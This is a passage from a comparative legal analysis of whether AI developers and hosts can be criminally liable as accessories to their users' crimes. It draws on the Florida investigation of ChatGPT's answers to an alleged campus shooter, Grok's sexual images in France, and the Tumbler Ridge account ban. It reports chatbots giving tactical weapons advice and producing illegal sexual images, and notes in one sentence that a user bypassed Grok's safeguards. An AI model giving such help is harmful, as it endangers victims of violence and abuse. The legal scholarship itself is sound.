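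Actively helping a criminal and failing to stop him are hard to tell apart when a service is automated. Suppose the owner of a vending machine for kitchen knives sees on a security camera a customer who has told him he will stab his wife. If the owner unlocks the machine for the customer, he helps. If he only watches the customer buy a knife, he has merely failed to switch the machine off. A hosted chatbot also answers without anyone at the company doing anything, but the company's own computers produce every answer, whereas the vending machine does not make the knives. German courts distinguish acts from omissions by asking where the main weight of the blame lies, and that test could support either view of the chatbot.

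The prosecutor's task is easier if an employee intervened in the user's favour, for example by lifting a suspension. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked for several weeks after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her. The order was civil, but an employee who restored such an account knowing of the complaint would be performing an act, and she would know which user she was helping.

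### The Florida investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made both accusations against OpenAI. On 21 April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors have charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and attempted murder and intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026). His trial was due to begin on 19 October, and the court file contains more than 200 AI messages (NPR, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). Uthmeier says that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about which weapon and ammunition to use, and about when and where on campus he would meet the most people.

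The investigation is based on a provision of the Florida Statutes, *Principal in first degree* (2024). Anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence is a principal in the first degree if somebody commits or attempts it. Florida lawyers therefore call even an accessory a principal, and an accessory faces the same penalty as the perpetrator.

The subpoenas listed by the Florida Attorney General's Office cover OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and its policies on reporting past, present or possible future crimes to the police. The period covered is March 2024 to April 2026. The prosecutors also want organisation charts for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT. Most of this bears on the accusation that OpenAI failed to report, although the provision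 on principals covers helping with a crime. The published list does not include records of who at OpenAI, if anyone, had seen Ikner's conversations, which would be the best evidence of intent. The prosecutors may have obtained these another way, since OpenAI says it is cooperating.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. She added that, after learning of the shooting, the company identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police (The Washington Post, *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter*, 2026).

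Uthmeier has since widened the dispute but has not announced charges against OpenAI. His office added the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida to the investigation, because the main suspect had used ChatGPT. In June he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer law. A federal judge returned that suit to the state courts in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Uthmeier asked a judge to halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company adopted more safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026).

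### If a person had given the answers

Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. He may be right, since a charge requires much less evidence than a conviction, but it is less certain that a jury would convict. A gun-shop assistant who answers one question about ammunition has done nothing wrong, but one who answers a whole series of questions, ending with when a campus is busiest, would probably realise what the customer had in mind.

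Florida's standard jury instruction, which the First District Court of Appeal quoted and approved in the robbery case *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013), requires more than awareness of the crime. The helper must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have said or done something that he meant to assist the crime and that did assist it. An assistant who understood the plan and kept answering out of indifference would not meet this test, although jurors could infer from his answers that he wanted the attack to happen.

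The comparison with a person also hides the difficulty of proving intent. A shop assistant who hears the last question remembers the earlier ones, so the same person understands the plan and gives the advice. At OpenAI, software processed the questions, and the people who built it had presumably never heard of Ikner. The model cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to find a human being with the required intent and then attribute that intent to the company.

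The engineers and managers who released ChatGPT are possible defendants. Uthmeier said that people should answer for it if they knew such events "might take place" and let the business operate anyway. That describes recklessness, since foreseeing that a stranger might commit murder is different from intending the murder. The subpoenaed policies will probably prove foresight, because a company that writes rules about users who threaten violence expects to have such users, but they prove very little about intent.

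A safety reviewer who read the conversation would be a more promising suspect, but there is no public evidence that any reviewer read it. If OpenAI found the account only after the shooting, probably no reviewer had understood the plan beforehand, though an automatic filter may have flagged messages that nobody read.

Adding up what different employees knew would not prove that intent either, because it could show at most that the company knew of a danger. A criminal law professor writing in the Daily Journal expects developers to have the defence that succeeded in *Lauria*, because they have no stake in their users' crimes.

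The lawyers AFP consulted therefore thought negligence or recklessness more plausible than complicity. In AFP's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah says that a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. According to the article, such charges are often only misdemeanours. In Florida, however, killing someone through culpable negligence is manslaughter, which carries up to 15 years in prison. On that charge the company would answer for its own carelessness, and the provision Uthmeier cited would be irrelevant.

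OpenAI's argument that the information was public is weak on contribution, because American law counts even slight and replaceable help. It is stronger on intent, and it has constitutional support. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed despite free speech protections, but the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. The maker of a general chatbot would not concede that. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the shooting, arguing among other things that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

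Uthmeier seems to recognise the difficulty, because he now wants a new law. At a press conference in September he asked what executives had designed, intended and known, and conceded that one cannot put a company behind bars (Perry 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). Nobody had drafted the bill yet. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* describes a plan to make a company liable when an AI product it owns, controls or merely distributes takes part in a crime. If the bill did not require intent, the prosecutor would no longer have to find the guilty employee. The reference to distribution might also cover Developer A, which published a general image model and cannot see what anyone does with it, though the emphasis on companies with "practical control" suggests that Uthmeier has hosts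 in mind.

### Grok and complicity in France

The question of continued service is more prominent in France, where it concerns the sexual images that X users were making in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Two members of the French parliament complained to prosecutors on 2 January, and the Paris prosecutor's office added the matter to an existing investigation of X, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. That investigation had begun over X's algorithms. French police and Europol searched the company's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The offences prosecutors listed included complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors.

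Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor then handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Judges take that step when they see serious or consistent evidence against someone, well before any trial. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, so the suspicions against her presumably concern the older parts of the case.

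Under Article 121-7 of the French Penal Code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps to prepare or commit an offence, even without wanting it to happen. French courts can also convict a company if one of its organs or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. These rules make it easier to prosecute a host in France than in Florida, where prosecutors must prove a conscious intent that the crime be done, or in Germany, where courts cannot convict a company.

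Managers would still have to know of something definite. Before the complaints, managers at xAI could say they had known only that image models attract this kind of request. That was hard to maintain after 2 January, because the images were appearing publicly on a platform owned by the same group and legislators were writing to prosecutors about them. X restricted the function to paying users instead of shutting it off, so a prosecutor would concentrate on images from the following days and weeks, and ask who had decided to keep it running and on what information.

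Complicity may not be the best charge. Grok often posted its images from its own account in reply to a user's public request, so xAI or X arguably distributed them itself. On that view, the case resembles Alien Chat more than a sale of tools. The companies can answer that users chose the photographs and gave the instructions. In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to produce illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The suit supports the company's claim that it does not accept such use, but it is weak evidence of what its managers accepted six months earlier.

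Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission also opened inquiries into X over Grok in January 2026. Both inquiries are administrative, and neither authority has to prove complicity.

### An account that OpenAI had closed

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months earlier, the alleged attacker had discussed gun violence scenarios with ChatGPT. According to NPR, which relies partly on The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's systems flagged the posts, and alarmed employees considered alerting the police. The company decided against it and banned the account, and the user then opened another one.

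Here OpenAI stopped serving the user once it had read the conversations, so the accusation of continued help fails for the first account. It is weak for the second too, unless someone knew that it belonged to the same person. The remaining accusation is that OpenAI failed to report the user. Lawsuits from September 2026 allege that its global affairs team overruled recommendations to contact the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has since sued OpenAI as well (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*), bringing the case in California (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

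These are civil claims. The allegation about the global affairs team would matter to a criminal court only if the employees had a legal duty to report. Proof that they kept quiet to protect the company's image would not create that duty, though it would make their silence more blameworthy.

### Who has to step in?

German law has the most developed answer. Under section 13 of the Criminal Code, a person who fails to prevent a crime can be liable for it only if they are a guarantor (*Garant*), someone legally responsible for preventing that result. Parents are guarantors for their children. People who control a dangerous thing, or who have created a danger by breaching a duty, are also guarantors and must keep it from harming others. The managers of the leather-spray company therefore had to recall their product.

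Employees can take on a company's duty to prevent crimes as part of their job. In 2009 the BGH upheld the conviction of the head of the legal department and internal audit at Berlin's public street-cleaning company. He knew that the company was overcharging property owners and did nothing, which made him an accessory to fraud by omission. The judges remarked that compliance officers will normally have such a duty. But the duty covers crimes that people inside the firm commit in its business, while a safety reviewer at Developer B deals with crimes by customers. The reviewer's position is closer to that of a landlord, whom German courts do not expect to prevent crimes in his flats unless the premises are themselves a special source of danger.

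A prosecutor could argue that the chatbot became such a source when it gave the future gunman tactical advice. The argument is strongest if B's filters were below the accepted standard at the time, because B would then have helped create the danger through its own breach of duty. An employee who finds only a confession in the logs is in a better legal position than one who finds that the chatbot has already helped the user.

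German prosecutors have an easier route in section 138. Anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder, or one of several other serious crimes, while it can still be prevented and fails to tell the authorities or the intended victim faces up to five years in prison. No special relationship is necessary. The offence is much less serious than being an accessory to murder, which carries three to fifteen years, and it describes the reviewer's fault more accurately.

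Japanese courts also require a duty to act, and they do not find one easily. In 2000 the Sapporo High Court convicted a mother as an accessory for not trying to stop her partner from fatally beating her small son. But in 1999 the Tokyo High Court acquitted an employee of an amusement business who knew of a plan to rob the firm of its takings and told nobody. The court reasoned that preventing such crimes was not part of his job. That reasoning could count against a safety reviewer, whose job includes looking for dangerous users. However, her employer gave her that task for its own purposes, so a Japanese judge might hesitate to treat it as a duty to the public.

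English judges have sometimes treated failing to use a power of control over someone as helping them. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), a car owner who sat beside a speeding driver and let the driver carry on was guilty of aiding the offence. B can close an account as easily as the owner could have told the driver to slow down, but the owner was there and watching. English law imposes no general duty to report a planned murder, but section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to withhold information that might prevent an act of terrorism. B's reviewer would therefore need to work out whether the gunman was acting for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

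### The European hosting rule and its American counterpart

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal information that a user has stored with it, as long as it has no actual knowledge of the illegal content or activity and acts quickly once it gains that knowledge. The protection extends to criminal law, so where it applies, a German prosecutor cannot rely on conditional intent. Under Article 8, a member state may not impose a general duty to monitor. Under Article 7, a host does not lose protection merely by looking for illegal content in good faith, which reduces the incentive not to look.

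Article 6 covers the storage of information that "a recipient of the service" provides, such as a photograph that a user uploads to a chatbot. It probably does not cover the chatbot's answer, which comes from the provider's own model, although the courts have yet to decide. Similarly, Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability under state law, including state criminal law, only for information that others provide. A company whose model composes an answer is at least partly its author. If Section 230 did cover ChatGPT's answers, it would seriously threaten Florida's investigation, but the shield does not apply to federal criminal law.

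Article 18 of the Digital Services Act closely fits Tumbler Ridge. A host that becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life must promptly inform the authorities, even if the crime is only likely to happen. A breach can lead to an administrative fine of up to six per cent of worldwide turnover. Whether a chatbot that keeps its users' conversations counts as a host is unsettled. If it does, banning the user does not discharge the duty.

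### An order in China, and silence in America

In China, a network service provider commits a crime under Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law if it neglects its legal duties to manage network security, refuses to correct this after a regulator orders it to, and thereby causes serious consequences such as the mass spread of illegal information. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and courts can also convict companies. Under a 2019 judicial interpretation, 200 illegal videos or 2,000 other illegal items are enough to count as a mass spread.

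A provider commits the crime in Article 286-1 only if it refuses a regulator's order to change its conduct. It therefore always gets a warning first, which Article 287-2, the offence of helping network crime, does not guarantee. Prosecutors have seldom used Article 286-1. The underlying duties are broad, however. Under Article 14 of the interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers a user engaged in illegal activity must warn the user or limit their service, keep the records and report to the authorities. A Chinese company in OpenAI's position at Tumbler Ridge would probably have breached that duty, but it would not have committed a crime under Article 286-1 unless it had also refused a regulator's order.

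American law contains no general duty to report a crime that somebody else is planning. The federal offence of misprision of felony requires a felony that has already happened and an active step to conceal it. Even a duty to protect is hard to enforce through criminal law. In 2023 a Florida jury acquitted Scot Peterson, the armed deputy who stayed outside while a gunman killed pupils at a school in Parkland.

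The main exception for online services concerns child abuse. Federal law requires a provider that knows of apparent child abuse images on its service to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The largest providers risk a fine of up to 850,000 dollars for a first wilful failure. Providers do not have to search for such images, and they may choose whether to report abuse that is only planned. In an emergency that threatens life, the federal law on stored communications lets a provider disclose a conversation to the authorities but does not require it to. Under the *Tarasoff* judgment of 1976, a therapist in California whose patient threatens to kill an identifiable person must take steps to protect that person, but this is a civil duty. Some private claimants suing chatbot makers may in effect be asking judges to extend it.

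### Developer B before and after the flag

As long as nobody at Developer B has noticed the future gunman, none of these rules makes its staff accessories or punishes their silence. An automatic flag alone is no basis for knowledge in any of the five systems, or for a call to the police, because almost everyone flagged can be harmless. Suppose that B has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack, and that its filter flags 45 of these along with one in every thousand harmless users. It then flags about 500,000 people, and the chance that any one of them is an attacker is about one in 11,000.

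Suppose next that reviewers narrow the flagged accounts to 500, with 40 of the attackers among them, so that 8% of the accounts are dangerous. A reviewer of any one account has good reason to suspect something, and under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act that might be enough to require a report. But an 8% chance is well short of the "extremely probable" crime that made the German bank employee an accessory, and a Florida prosecutor would be nowhere near proving conscious intent. Most real cases will probably look like this, and Tumbler Ridge may have been one of them.

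The table covers the rarer case in which a reviewer reads the whole conversation and is convinced that the user will shoot people. In the middle column, she leaves the account open and the chatbot answers more questions about weapons. In the right-hand column, she closes the account and tells nobody.

| System | Account stays open | Account closed, police not told |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Accessory to murder if leaving it open is an act or she is a guarantor; otherwise failure to report | Failure to report a planned crime |
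| Japan | Possibly an accessory, if a court finds an act or a duty | No offence without a duty to act |
| China | Accessory unlikely without joint action; breach of administrative duties | Breach of the administrative duty to report |
| United States (Florida) | Not an accessory unless she wanted the shooting | No offence |
| England | Possibly an accessory, if she intended to assist | No offence unless the plan is terrorist |

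A Chinese prosecutor cannot use Article 287-2 here, because the gunman does not commit his crime through an information network. In Germany, her employer's rules may decide who faces trial. If she reports the conversation to a manager who has the authority to contact the police, she may have done what her position allowed. If the manager, who now also knows about the plan, decides not to contact them, the manager becomes the obvious suspect. However, Section 138 applies to each of them personally, and an internal report that she knows will go no further does not inform the authorities.

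## Which rules deter useful work and which leave dangerous help unpunished

A reviewer who learns of a planned shooting and leaves the gunman's account open would probably face trial in Germany but not in Florida. The table lists the likely verdicts on all four example developers.

Developers A and B each have more than one row because the verdict depends on what they know. A's extra row assumes it has learned that 40 per cent of its users make illegal images, does not care, and publishes a new version anyway. B's position changes once a reviewer has read the future gunman's conversation and is convinced that he will shoot people. The verdicts cover helping with the user's crime and supplying banned content, but not negligent killing, which is a separate risk for B.

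| | Germany | Japan | China | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open image model with filters | Not liable: no reason to suspect this user | Not liable: few users offend | Not liable: no clear knowledge | Not liable: no purpose | Unclear: belief that somebody will offend |
| A, if it knows that 40% of users offend | Unclear: test untried on crowds | Likely liable: more than an exceptional few | Unclear: helping offence covers only network crime | Not liable: no purpose | Likely liable: belief, with a weak defence |
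| B: chatbot, conversation unread | Not liable: no knowledge | Not liable: no knowledge | Not liable: no knowledge | Not liable: no knowledge | Not liable: no knowledge |
| B, if a reviewer is convinced and leaves the account open | Likely liable: accessory, or failure to report | Unclear: needs an act or a duty | Not liable: no joint crime | Not liable: no purpose | Unclear: needs an intention to assist |
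| C: app rewritten to give banned content | Likely liable: supplies it | Likely liable: distributes it | Likely liable: produces and disseminates it | Likely liable: knowingly supplies it | Likely liable: makes or supplies it |
| D: scam model sold to known fraudsters | Likely liable: knows the buyers' plans | Likely liable: knows the buyers' plans | Likely liable: tool made for crime | Likely liable: jurors may infer purpose | Likely liable: article designed for fraud |

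C and D each tailored a product to something illegal, and every system has a charge that covers this, provided that local law bans C's content. D's conviction is least certain in the United States, because D does not care whether the frauds succeed and jurors would have to infer a purpose from the model's lack of any lawful use.

### Indifferent supply to a crowd

The systems differ most in how they treat a supplier who knows that many users are criminals but serves everyone anyway. One can compare them by what share of users must be offenders before the supplier is guilty.

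On a literal reading of section 45 of England's Serious Crime Act, the share of users who commit crimes hardly matters, because the developer of any widely used model can be practically certain that some will. In Japan the offenders must be more than an exceptional few, and 40 per cent was enough to meet that test in the Winny case. New York's offence of criminal facilitation requires the helper to believe that the person helped probably intends a crime, which suggests a share above one half. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) has convicted helpers who thought a crime extremely probable, so the share there may have to be higher still. Under the ordinary American purpose test, no share is enough in itself, although it is good evidence of purpose if almost nobody uses the product lawfully.

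No court has set these figures for AI models, but the order is probably right. The literal English result is hard to defend at one in 10,000, because a developer could avoid it only by not publishing or by staying small, and the American result is hard to defend at eight in ten.

China's offence of helping network crime has no such threshold, so the verdict depends on what the supplier knew. Even if A knew of widespread misuse, it might not be guilty of the offence because its users work offline.

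Open release is also legally safer for the supplier than hosting in nearly every system, because a publisher learns nothing about how the model is used after the download. A developer who cared only about avoiding prosecution would therefore publish the model and give up a host's ability to stop a crime.

### Two kinds of error

A rule on accessories can fail by deterring lawful work, as when somebody gives up a useful project for fear of a punishment that the courts would not, or should not, impose. It can also fail by leaving culpable help unpunished, as when somebody knowingly contributes to serious crime and no charge fits. A vague offence that prosecutors never use can fail in both ways, because it deters careful people without punishing careless ones.

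It is hard to measure how much useful work a rule deters, because projects that nobody started leave no record. Unpunished dangerous help is also hard to measure because, although it leaves victims, it is hard to tell without an investigation whether the supplier knew what the customers were doing.

### What fear of prosecution has stopped

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, which covers programs made for spying on data, has the best-documented history. It came into force in August 2007, and researchers began to remove exploit code, which takes advantage of security flaws, from their websites. SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007) reported that one of them, Stefan Esser, deleted all of his although he thought a prosecution unlikely.

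Thierry Zoller of the security firm n.runs wrote on the Full Disclosure mailing list in 2007 that many German companies and researchers had withdrawn tools "in fear of litigation". His own firm put its program for cracking Bluetooth connections back online to test the law. HD Moore, the American creator of Metasploit, a collection of attack tools that security testers use, told Dark Reading, "I'm staying out of Germany" (*Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law*).

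Two years later, The Register's *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one* (2009) reported that many security companies had announced they were leaving Germany, that nobody had been prosecuted under the section, and that hacking tools were spreading as before. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies actually left. In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) limited the section to programs built for crime.

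Security researchers are still afraid after the ruling. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper of the German Informatics Society, still treats section 202c as a ban on hacking tools. It draws on three workshops and several interviews held in May and June 2026 with security researchers, people from the car industry and digital-rights groups. According to the paper, volunteers who find a flaw often avoid telling the manufacturer and instead go through the Federal Office for Information Security or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, which then have too many reports to handle. House searches, confiscated equipment and lawyers' fees frighten people as much as convictions do.

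The society has opposed section 202c since 2007, so its white paper is not neutral, and three workshops cannot show how common the fear is. Some of that fear is not about tools. The white paper's main example is an IT specialist who found a password in software from a company called Modern Solution and used it to look at customer data. The white paper attributes his conviction to section 202c, but he was charged with unauthorised access under section 202a and fined 3,000 euros. Research Professional News' *Analysis bemoans legal threats to IT researchers* (2021) describes an earlier study by the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe, which concluded that German law discourages public bodies from security research.

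The most thorough study comes from Britain and the United States. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 security researchers about 130 projects and incidents over three decades, along with eight professionals who support such researchers, including lawyers. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarises the results. Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had found security flaws and kept them secret for fear of the consequences. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for a collection of such flaws. The researcher declined, but the offer shows that deterring researchers from disclosing flaws can itself create a danger.

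The same study also weakens the case against criminal law. The interviewees named contract law, mainly websites' terms of service, as a risk far more often than the American hacking statute, which came second. Since the study recruited people with experience of legal risk, it cannot show what share of all researchers give up projects. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker 2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, found that half had received at least one legal threat and that most had not retracted or changed their work. The survey may well miss people who dropped a project before anyone could threaten them.

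Nearly all of this evidence concerns breaking into systems, not helping others to commit crimes. One dispute among German lawyers comes closer to the question of help. Some researchers run honeypots, decoy machines with deliberate weaknesses, to watch attackers. Criminals who flood a website with data until it fails often use other people's machines to multiply the traffic, and the honeypot may be among them. In the criminal policy journal KriPoZ (2024), Georgia Stefanopoulou discusses scholars who would treat the researcher as an accessory to computer sabotage. They argue that the rules on neutral acts do not apply, because the researcher intends the criminal to use the machine, and that a good motive is irrelevant.

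Others object that honeypots, like testing software, serve security as well as crime, and Stefanopoulou thinks the argument for intent is too sweeping. A laboratory would face the same argument if it put a weakly protected AI model online to study how fraudsters use it. But the article concerns a legal risk and does not show that any researcher has switched off a honeypot.

Techdirt's *Japanese Supreme Court Says Developer Of File Sharing Software Not Guilty* quotes an editorial about the "negative psychological effect" of the Winny prosecution on developers in Japan and predicts a massive chilling effect, but nobody appears to have measured one. The Chinese figures on the helping offence mostly concern people who sold bank cards, so they don't show whether programmers changed their plans.

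There is even less evidence about AI. No survey seems to have asked AI developers whether the law on accessories affects what they release, and no company appears to have said that it withheld a model for fear of prosecution. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that German law may unintentionally criminalise the sharing of open-weight models, but this is a prediction. In November 2026 the Chinese security company ThreatBook did withdraw the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for testing defences, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). But attackers had been abusing the tool, so the company had reason to withdraw it even if it did not fear prosecution.

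The history of section 202c suggests that vague wording can make careful people withdraw lawful tools within weeks, and that a favourable court ruling does not fully reassure them. How much useful AI work the five systems prevent is unknown.

### Attacks with freely available tools

Harm from AI tools that anyone can download is much better documented. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed software that lets AI agents carry out an attack, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so hosting a model does not always keep criminals out.

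The agency named six such programs, most prominently Artex. Their makers designed them to simulate attacks on a client's systems with permission. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI warning that attackers have used Artex since at least August against manufacturers, banks, governments, hospitals and others around the world. They reportedly used it in October to break into the European Commission.

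No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone for publishing Artex or the open models that run it. That does not prove a gap in the law, because the publishers may have had no guilty mind. A programmer who released Artex for security testers in good faith was in much the same position as Developer A.

People who still distribute the program after the warnings are in a different position, because anyone who has read the FBI's warning knows that criminals use it. The journalist Joseph Cox (2026) reports in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* that the original author may have taken Artex down but that several others were offering it to anyone. The title of a companion article, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026), quotes one distributor's refusal to delete a copy.

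An American prosecutor would still have to show that this distributor wanted the attacks to succeed. In Germany the program probably falls outside section 202c because its maker designed it for testing, and the distributor knows nothing about any individual downloader.

The Winny test might lead to a different result. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found more than 1,400 copies of Artex exposed on the internet, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. If a tenth of all users were attackers, a Japanese judge would have to decide whether they were still an exceptional few. But the exposed copies may not be typical, because careful testers probably hide theirs better.

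England has a more suitable charge. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. The maximum sentence is two years. The prosecutor would have to prove more than a belief that someone might misuse the program.

The argument that attackers gain little from these programs would help a distributor more in seeking a lighter sentence than as a defence, because an accessory's help need only make the crime easier. The British agency said that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that ordinary security measures would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, but also that these programs make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough.

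Prosecutors have mostly pursued suppliers who adapted their products to illegal content, such as the makers of Alien Chat. The missing cases involve people who keep distributing a general tool although they know what some users do with it. It is uncertain how many of them are culpable, but the distributors of Artex suggest that such people exist.

### Charging decisions and long trials

The verdicts in the table assume that somebody brings a case. German prosecutors must in principle pursue every offence for which they have sufficient evidence, although they can drop minor ones. Japanese prosecutors may drop any case, however strong the evidence, and since Japanese courts convict more than 99 per cent of defendants, the decision to charge matters more than the trial. English prosecutors ask whether a trial is in the public interest, and this test is Developer A's best practical protection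 against section 45. In China, charges under Article 287-2 fell by more than 60 per cent in one year, although its wording did not change.

Prosecutors' restraint helps developers only while it lasts. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal hacking statute. The researchers whom Pisaniello and colleagues describe doubted that such improvements would last, because many rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

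An acquittal can also come too late to help the defendant much. Isamu Kaneko, Winny's author, waited more than seven years from his arrest to his final acquittal and died in 2013, aged 42. FedEx spent two years under indictment before prosecutors dropped the case. The head of CompuServe's German subsidiary cleared his name after about 18 months, but, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out, no statute settled the position of German internet providers until 2007.

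Rules that depend on intent therefore protect innocent developers less than the table suggests. Investigators look for evidence of intent in messages and on computers, so they may search a developer's home before anyone can tell whether the case is strong. A limit on the kind of help that counts as criminal, such as the German rule on services that would be useful without any crime, can end a case earlier. The American purpose test favors developers at trial, but a prosecutor with a few embarrassing chat messages can often bring a case to trial.

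### Suppliers in another country

An AI developer can publish a model in one country and have users in all the others. On paper, most of the five systems can reach such a developer:

- In Germany, an accessory commits the offence both where the accessory acts and where the principal does.
- In Japan, the Supreme Court held in 1994 that someone who helps from abroad with a crime committed in Japan is subject to Japanese law.
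- In England, the offences of assisting crime apply wherever the supplier was, provided that the supplier believed the crime might take place at least partly in England or Wales.
- China's code applies if either the act or its result occurs in China.
- American federal courts can generally try a foreigner for helping a crime that takes place in the United States.

German law goes further still, because people who act in Germany can be accessories to conduct abroad even if it is lawful there. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, drawn images of child abuse are not a crime in Japan. A developer in Munich who knowingly helped a user in Osaka publish such drawings could therefore be convicted, although the user could not.

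However, the defendant is seldom in the prosecutors' country. Germany does not extradite its citizens outside the European Union except to international courts, China does not extradite its citizens at all, and extradition treaties normally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. If the developer of Artex is a Chinese citizen living in China, an American indictment would have little effect unless that person travelled abroad. An American student charged in Germany over an image model could resist extradition by arguing that her conduct is not a crime in the United States, because she lacked the purpose that American law requires.

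Careful developers who travel and have reputations to protect may adjust to the strictest law that could apply to them, as Moore did when he avoided Germany. Anonymous developers can stay in a country that will not extradite them. A strict national rule can therefore deter useful work abroad without reaching the most dangerous suppliers, and a lenient one exposes victims in other countries.

### Regulation and damages instead of punishment

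A gap in criminal law matters less if a regulator or a civil court can fill it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. It now also prohibits releasing an image system without adequate safeguards against abuse images. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 35 million euros or seven per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. The fine falls on the company and requires no proof of intent.

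In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The liability rule would suit cases with no human principal, such as the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. Its effect is less clear when a user deliberately commits fraud, since the model then does what the user intends.

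These measures target companies with an address and money. They could replace most criminal charges against Developer B, whose worst failure would be a poor procedure for handling dangerous users. They would do little about D, who can sell a scam model through an encrypted channel and disappear, or about strangers who republish Artex. Punishment is still needed for D and those strangers, even if the police rarely catch them.

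Civil liability can deter useful work too. A university group could fear a claim for damages that needs no proof of fault as much as a criminal charge that strictly requires intent. But a company can insure against damages, unlike prison, and include the cost in its prices.

### Proposals for reform

The German Informatics Society wants intruders to be punishable only if they meant to do harm, and section 202c narrowed or abolished so that the law punishes using hacking tools rather than making them. The first change would benefit an intruder who reads strangers' medical records out of curiosity. Abolishing section 202c would also let the maker of an undisguised intrusion kit escape punishment if the police arrested his customers before they attacked anyone. Writing the Constitutional Court's reading into the statute would be safer, and developers would not need to find a 2009 ruling to learn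 that testing tools are lawful.

Other countries exempt good-faith researchers. Poland does not punish people who act solely to secure a system. Under a Portuguese decree of December 2025, the researcher must have no financial motive, cause no damage and report the flaw promptly. Belgium requires a prompt report to its cybersecurity centre. An earlier German draft also exempted security research, but according to heise online's *The new cybercriminal law*, the exact scope of the exemption was partly unclear to researchers. The main objection to these exemptions is that they cover people who enter a system, not people who publish a tool or a model. A similar exemption for testing AI models would be valuable, particularly where a successful test produces an illegal image.

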